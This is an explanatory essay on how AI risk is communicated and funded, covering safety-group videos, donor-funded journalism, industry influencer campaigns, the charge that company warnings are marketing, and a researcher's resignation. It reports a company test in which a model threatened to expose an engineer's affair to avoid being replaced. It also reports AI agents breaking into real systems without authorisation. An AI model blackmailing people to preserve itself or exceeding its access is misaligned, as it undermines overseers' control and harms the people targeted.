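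The institute chose messengers whom viewers would find hard to dismiss. Its announcement quoted Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Few people will argue with a bereaved mother the way experts argue with each other's forecasts. Her experience is strong evidence that chatbots can endanger children, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, the institute's main concern. A viewer moved by her testimony may want only age limits on chatbots.

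Huxiu also reported that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had turned down an agency that offered her a finished script about AI destroying humanity and would not name its client. Nobody has traced the money, so the offer cannot be attributed to any safety group. If her account is right, somebody was willing to hide both the sponsor and the scriptwriter, which is worse than anything in the *SciShow* arrangement.

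### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put a price on all this attention. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that has paid for such videos, so he had some interest in the answer. They scored each channel with the formula

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

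The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. The audience term is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population and higher for someone with more influence or resources. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys its message, and how important the message is, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear.

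One fund had given Miles about $300,000 over three years, so the analysis assumed that his ten years of videos had cost $1 million. It estimated that viewers had watched 31.6 million minutes, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. It weighted his audience at 12, and his fidelity is 1 because his videos are the standard. That makes about 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, before any deduction for alignment.

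A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl would have cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, or 7.5 minutes of viewing per dollar. Counting an American viewer three times as much as the average person raises the figure to about 22. Miles therefore seems to be about 17 times better value than the advertisement, but only about four times better without the audience weights. His audience weight of 12 came largely from asking people in the field which AI safety YouTuber came to mind. Some of them had careers in it partly because of his videos, so the method is a sensible way to measure recruitment but a poor way to measure public opinion.

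The inputs were also questionable. One creator replied under the article that Abramovitch and Chen had overstated his costs by a factor of three and undercounted his viewing minutes by a factor of ten, and that his score should be 389 instead of 18. He also noticed that they had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with the 17 million views of its whole channel, including *Slaughterbots*. The podcast had about a million. He added that some podcasts buy part of their audience through advertising, and that those views shouldn't count as a sign of popularity.

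Numbers like these quickly become useful for raising money. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* put the return at about 120 viewer minutes per dollar and called this "attention arbitrage", meaning that attention could be bought for less than it was worth.

Whether it was worth more depends on what happens after people watch. Minutes watched don't measure whether viewers understood the argument, believed it, remembered it a month later or acted on it. 80,000 Hours spent about $126,000, including staff time, on a video retelling *AI 2027* that later passed 10 million views. When it evaluated its own videos, it guessed that an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading its website. The upper estimate is a hundred times the lower one, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between channels that the formula was meant to measure.

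### Is awareness the bottleneck?

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that safety groups worry too much about what happens after people hear their message. Most members of the public and most policymakers, he says, have never heard of superintelligence, the extinction risk or what it would take to prevent it. He thinks other groups act as if people had heard the case and rejected it, and so worry about respectability and the Overton window instead of just informing people.

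His method is for ControlAI to first get people's attention, through advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails to politicians, and then give them the information. Experts had warned him that politicians could not bear to hear about extinction or binding rules, and that he should stick to current issues. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign by February 2026. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the number of backers later passed 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada.

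This is some of the best evidence that blunt messages do not automatically alienate politicians. It refutes the prediction that no respectable politician would put their name to such a campaign. It is weaker evidence about awareness in general, because politicians who agree to a briefing from a group called ControlAI are probably more open to its message than their colleagues. A backbencher also risks very little by backing a campaign, and none of these politicians has yet had to choose between a ban on superintelligence and a data centre in their constituency.

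The Seismic Foundation's finding suggests another obstacle, which is that people can know about extinction risk, think it possible and still rank it below losing their jobs. James Druckman's distinction between persuasion and framing applies here, because these people already hold the belief but give it little weight, and repeating the information might not change that. Alfour could answer that people ranked extinction last because they had never heard it explained properly. The ranking alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

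The Center for AI Safety also called public awareness the biggest single bottleneck, in a June 2026 advertisement for a social media manager paid $120,000 to $160,000 a year. The manager would recruit creators and people who cut long videos into clips, to "build the amplifier network". By October the center was working with Team Human, a campaign fronted by creators who claimed more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the engineer Mark Rober and the animation studio Kurzgesagt. The campaign's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements, and the center promised to deliver its signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

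The 300 million figure will count many people several times, since anyone may subscribe to both Rober and Kurzgesagt, and the subscribers themselves didn't sign. The creators' reasons for signing vary. One cited the AI agents that had hacked a real company that July. Another signed to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation. If Alfour is right that people mostly need to hear about the risk, it may not matter much which of these concerns they hear about first. MIRI would disagree, because it thinks only the full message can win strong enough laws.

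### Paying for journalism

Donors have also paid for reporting, which is harder to classify than an advertisement. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, places fellows in newsrooms and pays their salaries. It also makes grants of $1,000 to $15,000 for individual stories and runs its own publication, *Transformer*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the center's funders. The most prominent is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, through which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donates. The Future of Life Institute contributed in 2024.

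A news organisation that accepts a fellow gets a specialist reporter whose wages come partly from people with strong views on the reporter's subject. NBC disclosed to readers that the Tarbell Center pays its fellow's salary and that the Future of Life Institute helps fund the center. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* presented the arrangement as donors buying influence over the news.

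The center's rules are meant to prevent that by barring the center and its donors from controlling what fellows write. The center says it picks applicants for their journalism and understanding of AI, regardless of ideology. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their newsrooms "maintain complete autonomy from Tarbell". *Transformer* makes the same promise in its *Editorial standards and ethics*, where it also states that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

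These rules address direct interference, such as a donor asking for a paragraph to be removed. They cannot address donors' influence over the choice of subject, because the grants are meant to influence that choice. Tarbell Grants' *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts* offers funding for stories on current and future harms from the most advanced models, on how the leading companies work and on lobbying over AI policy. A story about AI helping radiologists would presumably not fit. Every funded article could be accurate and fair, and the grants would still lead readers to see more articles about harm. In Robert Entman's terms, the donors have made some aspects of AI more salient.

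Funding journalism this way isn't necessarily bad. Investigative reporting is expensive, and AI companies have large press offices to publicise what AI does well. Publishers also have financial ties to those companies. The *Washington Post* disclosed in its investigation of safety groups that it has a content partnership with OpenAI. Nobody has shown that either kind of money altered a particular article, but it is useful for readers to know about both.

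### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Some critics see the videos, fellowships and grants as parts of one operation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has argued since 2023 that a few billionaires built a network of groups to spread fear of extinction, and that these groups tested their messages the way advertisers do. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, called the network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and blamed it for Americans' poor opinion of AI. From the New World's *The Past and Future of AI Safety* argues that the Center for AI Safety used Open Philanthropy's money to give lawmakers a one-sided story while mainstream researchers were busy with their work.

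Much of what the critics say about funding is correct. A small number of donors did pay for a large part of the movement. The philanthropy that supports the Tarbell Center also gave about $2.8 million to Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that covers AI risk. Two major donors, Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. This is the critics' strongest evidence, since they believe strict rules would favour Anthropic over its competitors. Anthropic replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Daniel Kokotajlo denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but conceded "a real risk" that many are too cozy with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

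The groups share donors, but they contradict each other in public too often for one person to be directing them. MIRI accuses moderates of hiding what they think. The Center for AI Safety organised the November statement that called Anthropic unsafe, which a front organisation would be unlikely to do to a company its patrons had invested in. Money also does not explain why Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, though it may explain how widely such warnings spread.

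There is also evidence against Sacks's claim that the campaign caused Americans' hostility to AI. The Seismic Foundation found that extinction, the campaign's main message, came last among their worries about AI. If the campaign had caused the hostility, one would expect extinction to be a main worry. Americans seem to dislike AI for reasons of their own, and the safety groups are trying to make use of hostility that already existed.

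In September 2026, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* made a further version of the charge against the outside evaluators who test AI models for danger. It compares them to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation, and notes that some are the same people. It is reasonable to ask who checks the evaluators before a law puts them inside every AI company. But the article also criticizes METR, an evaluation group, because its chief executive has advocated open borders, which has no bearing on the quality of its tests.

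Merve Hickok, who leads a nonprofit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, criticised both camps. She told the *Post* that the money had polarised the field, so policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while civil rights get too little attention.

### The industry's own campaign

The companies' allies had more money. In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new network built around a super PAC. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that the network had $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties.

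The network later advertised a total of more than $140 million, including pledges. Citation Needed, which tracks the network's finances, counted $75.1 million raised in the current election cycle. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the main committee had $31.5 million left at midyear, after transferring $20 million to affiliates. It also reported that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

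The safety side has its own super PACs. Two former members of Congress, Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, founded the Public First network to oppose Leading the Future. The network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, campaigns against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit offshoot, Build American AI, which focuses on public opinion. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described the offshoot's purpose as advertising in favor of federal rules on AI instead of state ones. As a nonprofit, Build American AI does not have to name its donors.

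In spring 2026 the magazine *WIRED* revealed that Build American AI was paying influencers too. *The Influence Machine* reports that a marketing agency offered lifestyle creators on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. In the sample scripts, creators would accuse China of taking Americans' jobs, and one script ended "I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who post about family life, and viewers would not learn who had paid for the videos.

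This is clearly worse by the standards that critics applied to ControlAI. *SciShow*'s viewers could see that ControlAI was the sponsor and look up what it wanted. Someone watching one of these videos would think that a person they followed for recipes had become worried about China. The closest equivalent on the other side is the offer made to Hossenfelder, whose source is unknown.

Opponents of the industry also overstated the story. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) names OpenAI and Palantir as funders, but the known donors were Brockman and the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, not the companies. OpenAI said that it had no organisational tie to Leading the Future and had given it no company money. The law does distinguish between company and personal donations, though a voter might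 fairly wonder how much that matters when the donor is OpenAI's president.

Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. *Transformer*'s *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* showed from Google and Meta's advertising records that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements to collect sign-ups, or roughly a dollar each. The advertisements asked people to help America "beat China" by entering their contact details, and some could have suggested that the group wanted tougher regulation. Carson called the list "vaporware". *Transformer* is not neutral here, since its main funder also funds many of the groups on the other side. But the spending figures came from the platforms' data, and the same article criticised Public First Action for attacking Big Tech with Anthropic's money.

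The Midas Project, another critic of the industry, made the widest search for hidden payments. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links that more than 80 influencers had posted on X. The links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators by the click. At least two dozen of its campaigns concerned AI. Most of the posts carried no sign that anyone had paid for them, and only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

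The tracking links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but they rarely show who commissioned them. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. For most of the others, Model Republic had to infer the client by considering whose interests the article served. Those interests conflict. One of the most common themes was that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke", and Brockman is unlikely to have paid for that message. Some of what looks like an industry campaign may be a dispute within the industry or among Trump's supporters.

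Secret payments to influencers are common in American politics, and regulators have had trouble dealing with them. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes how California's campaign regulator investigated influencers who posted without disclosing that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them. The regulator closed the case without fining anyone.

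## Warnings from AI companies and the charge of marketing

An AI company that warns about its own product has no hidden sponsor, but it profits if people believe the product is extraordinarily powerful. OpenAI faced this problem in 2019, when it was still a little-known nonprofit. Anthropic, which several of the same people later founded, has faced it on a much larger scale since 2025.

### The text generator OpenAI held back

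On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It often needed a few tries to produce something good, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, but its best samples read like real news stories. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) expressed concern that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

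When OpenAI announced in 2019 that it would withhold the full version of GPT-2, it called the decision "an experiment" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected others to reproduce the model before long and mainly wanted time to discuss how to publish such work. It ended the announcement by inviting people excited about "cutting-edge language models" to apply for a job.

Headlines about GPT-2 left out OpenAI's uncertainty about whether the model was dangerous. *The Independent* ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* blamed both OpenAI and the press. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, writing half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such systems in general, and the journalists had conflated the two. OpenAI later explained that it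 had not known the model was dangerous but could not be sure it was safe.

Other researchers were angry that journalists had seen the results first, and their complaints were an early version of the charge that AI companies' warnings are hype. According to Packt Hub, the computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing others from checking its work. Mark Riedl called the announcement a "win-win-win" for OpenAI, saying it had done good research, made the research look more important by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world.

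Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, disagreed with colleagues who thought GPT-2 did not deserve news coverage, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He doubted whether secrecy would work. He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000, which a foreign government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford but a small group working on defences could not. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI should release the model.

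OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model that November, after students at Brown University had published a similar one. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's outside partners had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. But readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave a smaller version that was already public.

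In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) described monitoring online forums for people who planned to misuse GPT-2. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, and attributed it to news coverage of OpenAI's original announcement. The discussion had declined by mid-May.

The forecast was more premature than foolish, since machine-written spam and fake articles did become common once better models existed. Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that well-informed forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting their timing, scale and severity. Willison (2024) quoted Clark's essay in *GPT-2 five years later* and noted that anyone could by then train a model comparable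 to GPT-2 for about $20.

### A model that threatened an engineer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and published an unflattering test of it the same day. The test was set in a fictional company, where the model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

The BBC headlined its article "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Further down, it explained that Anthropic had left the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting its replacement, and that the company described such extreme behaviour as rare. Anthropic got a second round of coverage that June, when it reported that models from OpenAI, Google and other rivals had also resorted to blackmail in similar tests. This was useful context, and it also gave Anthropic's customers less reason to switch to a competitor.

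The test appeared in a system card, a document in which a company describes a model's abilities and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) called such stories perhaps "the best advertising money can't buy", because companies volunteer them and the public marvels at the results. Its example was OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which described the model tricking a person but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. That criticism applies less to Anthropic, which explained its set-up. Disclosure is also no longer entirely voluntary. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety information about new models.

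Anthropic's blackmail test reflected a general worry that AI agents might do harmful things their makers never asked for. That worry has gained support since Anthropic published the test, for instance when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated tools had tested five million times. Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others, so that they could repair their software before attackers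 had similar tools. It also withheld details of the flaws that were still unfixed, which was nearly all of them.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous since GPT-2. German banks consulted the authorities, and the Bank of England said testing for AI risks had intensified. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who had advised two American presidents, called Anthropic's announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said many of his colleagues thought the model was more or less what they had expected.

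OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further. Neowin's headline was *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI competed directly with Anthropic and had faced the same charge over GPT-2.

The claims about Mythos were much easier to check than those about GPT-2. Software maintainers had confirmed and repaired the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model and found it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time. A year earlier, no model could do any of them. AISI also acknowledged that its practice networks had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this to a striker scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

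Sceptics also doubted that the model was a major advance. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport pointed out that Anthropic had already credited its previous model with finding more than 500 such flaws, and that the score on one security test had risen from 66.6 to 83.1 per cent. Newport presented this gain as modest, but it cut the failure rate by about half.

Within weeks, OpenAI had put a rival model, GPT-5.5, on general sale. Schneier's (2026) *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* highlighted AISI's finding that the two were comparable. Sceptics took this as proof that Anthropic had exaggerated, but it also confirmed Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed one simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed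 another attack that no model had finished before. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that neither company had made up the ability. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, both models substantially exceeded the trend AISI had estimated, in which hacking ability doubled every 4.7 months.

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) described as modestly better on security tests than the model Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, had at first praised Anthropic's "admirable restraint". But in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* he called the episode "scare, hype, release" and noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had all put their names to the GPT-2 announcement.

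The pattern is real, but Anthropic had said from the start, in April, that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards. According to the reference site mythos.one, the public version, Claude Fable 5, passed risky requests about hacking to a weaker model, while the unrestricted version stayed limited to approved users. Marcus was therefore wrong to suggest that anyone could now buy what Anthropic had withheld. Anthropic had shown that the ability existed, but not that a general release in April would have been a disaster, and its restrictions make that impossible to test.

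### A cemetery during the World Cup

Anthropic's next warning was an advertisement, a film made with the agency Mother London and shown in July 2026 during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, described the opening, in which a house burns and software scans the faces in a crowd. A voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the film cuts to rows of gravestones. Halfway through, the questions become hopeful, and people wonder whether AI could cure diseases or make someone a better mother. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions".

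Anthropic said it wanted to understand the public better. According to *Inviting hard questions* (2026), the company had already surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users. It promised to report publicly on what it did about people's concerns. The film answered none of the questions, including the one about the brakes.

Altman wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire. Another popular post mocked the use of a half-second shot of gravestones to raise the question of stopping superintelligence. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* was more sympathetic, arguing that an AI company looks trivial if its advertisements are fun and insincere if they are serious. An advertisement can also prompt people to judge the advertiser.

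Three weeks after the film's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. This made the question about brakes look less like posturing. Anthropic partly answered it that November by delaying its next model, but continued to build more powerful ones.

### How danger could sell a product

Critics who call the warnings hype give three reasons why a company might benefit from frightening people. First, calling AI dangerous implies that it is powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, wrote that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". Second, technology that seems powerful attracts money. Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argued that the enormous sums invested in AI will pay off only if people adopt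 it almost everywhere, so the companies need a technology that sounds worth the price. Third, a frightened government may pass rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, accused executives of trying to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies would write themselves.

Many critics call this "criti-hype". The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word in 2021 to criticize academics and journalists who took companies' boasts at face value and merely recast the promised benefits as dangers. One of his examples was *The Social Dilemma*, which featured Tristan Harris. By October 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) was instead using the word for companies' exaggerated criticism of themselves. Vinsel's version is easier to defend because even sincere critics can spread exaggerated claims by repeating them, so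 it requires no theory about anyone's motives.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna make a related argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. They argue that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to end the world both treat the technology as enormously powerful and more or less inevitable. In their view, both groups distract from what the products actually do, which is often disappointing. This argument was stronger when the products were weaker, because a chatbot that invents legal cases is much better evidence against claims of vast power than a model that finds a flaw experts had missed for 27 years.

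In November 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He had made the same accusation against Anthropic a year earlier.

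Assessments and tests cost a small company proportionally more, unless the law exempts it. But the waiting period would apply first to the company with the strongest model, which at the time could well have been Anthropic, and the government could use its power to block training against Anthropic too. Sacks is right that Anthropic could easily comply with most of these rules, but that does not make them bad rules. As a technology investor, Sacks also has his own interests.

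Bode thinks AI companies want governments to make new rules, while Kayser-Bril thinks they want to avoid regulation. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compared the companies to cigarette makers, who held off regulation in the 1950s by calling for more research. He thought AI companies achieve something similar by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Different companies may want different things, but a theory is hard to test if both support for regulation and resistance to it count as confirmation.

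### Costs, old warnings and people with nothing to sell

If a warning is only marketing, it should not cost the company much. GPT-2 is a poor test of this, because OpenAI had no product sales to lose. Mythos is a better one, because Anthropic kept its best model off the market for two months, committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that maintain free software. But the credits cost Anthropic less than their face value and resembled free samples, because the recipients would later pay $25 per million units of text they put in and $125 per million they got out.

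Rob Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, thought the true cost was far higher, because releasing Mythos could have pushed Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Wiblin had not explained the figure, and suggested that the model might not have been ready and that Anthropic was building excitement before it sold shares. AISI's tests show that the model worked, but not whether Anthropic could have served it to millions of customers that April. Anthropic probably did give up revenue, but less than Wiblin believed.

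Some warnings are also bad advertisements. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagined Ford publishing a glossy report on the danger that its trucks might burst into flames. He meant that AI companies' warnings are absurd, but his comparison also shows, unintentionally, that danger does not usually sell trucks. It helps sales only when the dangerous ability is one that customers want. Banks will pay for a model that can break into any browser because it is evidently very good at programming, but few customers would want a model that blackmails the person in charge of it. The hype critique therefore explains the publicity for Mythos much better than it explains the blackmail test.

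Fear also hurts the whole industry. Technology leaders looked for a friendlier name for AI in 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if talk of extinction were such good advertising. A defender of the critique can answer that investors and voters are separate audiences, and that a company may gain more from investors than it loses with voters.

Some executives warned about AI before they had AI products to sell. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he told an audience that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". The first remark is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to sell ChatGPT, though the second suggests he also saw the business opportunity early.

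Neither Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, nor MIRI gains when OpenAI sells more subscriptions. Serazio answers that a warning can be part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He applied this to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest in September 2026, but also accepted that the risks may be real. On that reading, his critique describes an effect of the warnings and gives no reason to think them false. Critics who go further, such as Jones, have to explain what is wrong with the warnings themselves. Jones wrote in October 2026 that fears of losing control had not come to pass. Nobody has lost control of AI in general, but by then both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported agents breaking into real systems.

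Companies also see danger earlier than outsiders do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed that they work with new models weeks before the public gets them, so they often warn about progress nobody else can see. This is a reason both to listen to them and not to rely on their word. Giving AISI early access to Mythos is the best solution tried so far, because it let a body with nothing to sell confirm part of Anthropic's claim and qualify the rest.

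### Did the warnings start the race?

Safety advocates worry that publicity about AGI risk helped create the companies they now want to stop. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all heard the warnings, taken them seriously, and concluded that somebody careful should build AGI first.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told LessWrong the next year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced him and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference that MIRI had helped to start. But Legg has traced his interest in AGI to a book by Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to improve human life enormously, so the safety movement helped DeepMind more with contacts than with its founding idea.

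The evidence about OpenAI is stronger. In the blog post of February 2015, Altman recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had alarmed Elon Musk. That May he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It is better evidence than the founders' later statements because Altman wrote it privately and at the time, although he was also trying to interest a rich man known to fear Google's plans.

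In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing an opponent and likely exaggerating, but the post is consistent with what he had written in 2015.

Anthropic was founded by a group who left OpenAI. Dario Amodei has said that they believed models would keep improving if developers used more computing power, but that this alone would not make them safe. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that Amodei had co-led the team behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. The founders' concern about safety thus led them to create a third well-funded competitor in an industry they had already done a great deal to speed up.

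These statements show that the warnings influenced some founders, but not how much they sped up AGI research. Hinton's students had revived neural networks by 2012 for reasons unrelated to extinction, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's chatbots in 2017 while working on translation. Large companies would have built powerful AI anyway. OpenAI's heavy bet on ever larger models was less inevitable, and the success of ChatGPT made its rivals hurry. The warnings may have brought the race forward by some years, but any exact figure would be a guess.

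Announcing that a system is dangerous can also help competitors directly. Howard argued in 2019 that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it is possible. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 but announced that a bigger version of an existing model could write convincing text, and other groups had built comparable models by the end of the year.

The worry now applies less to advertisements aimed at the public. In 2010, a single investor who learned about AGI could make a large difference. By 2026, companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and investors already knew, without MIRI's posters, that it might be powerful.

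Governments are the main exception, because a government that hears about a dangerous technology may want it before its enemies get it. Anthropic encouraged this response in the Mythos announcement, writing that the model's hacking abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Its members were worried about China to begin with, so it is hard to tell how much talk of AGI's power influenced their recommendation.

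## Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By the next day his announcement had more than 115 million views.

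### The thread and the colleague who agreed

Coxon was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) quoted his prediction that AI systems would soon be "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", perhaps before the end of the decade. His colleagues could confirm or deny that claim because it was about their own beliefs.

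Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. His reply got 41 million views.

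Anthropic could hardly portray Hubinger as one unhappy former employee, as it could have done with Coxon, because Hubinger was still in charge of the work he was describing. ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, written for corporate communications staff, judged that the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon were a bigger problem for the company than Coxon was.

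The two men's deadlines were soon confused with each other. Coxon's "end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to about 2036. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post otherwise careful with dates and numbers, gave Hubinger's estimate as over 10 per cent "this decade". Hubinger's figure was also a personal estimate, with the same weaknesses as the survey answers that Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had made famous three years earlier.

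Coxon's argument was more moderate than its most quoted phrase. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems.

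### Views and interviews

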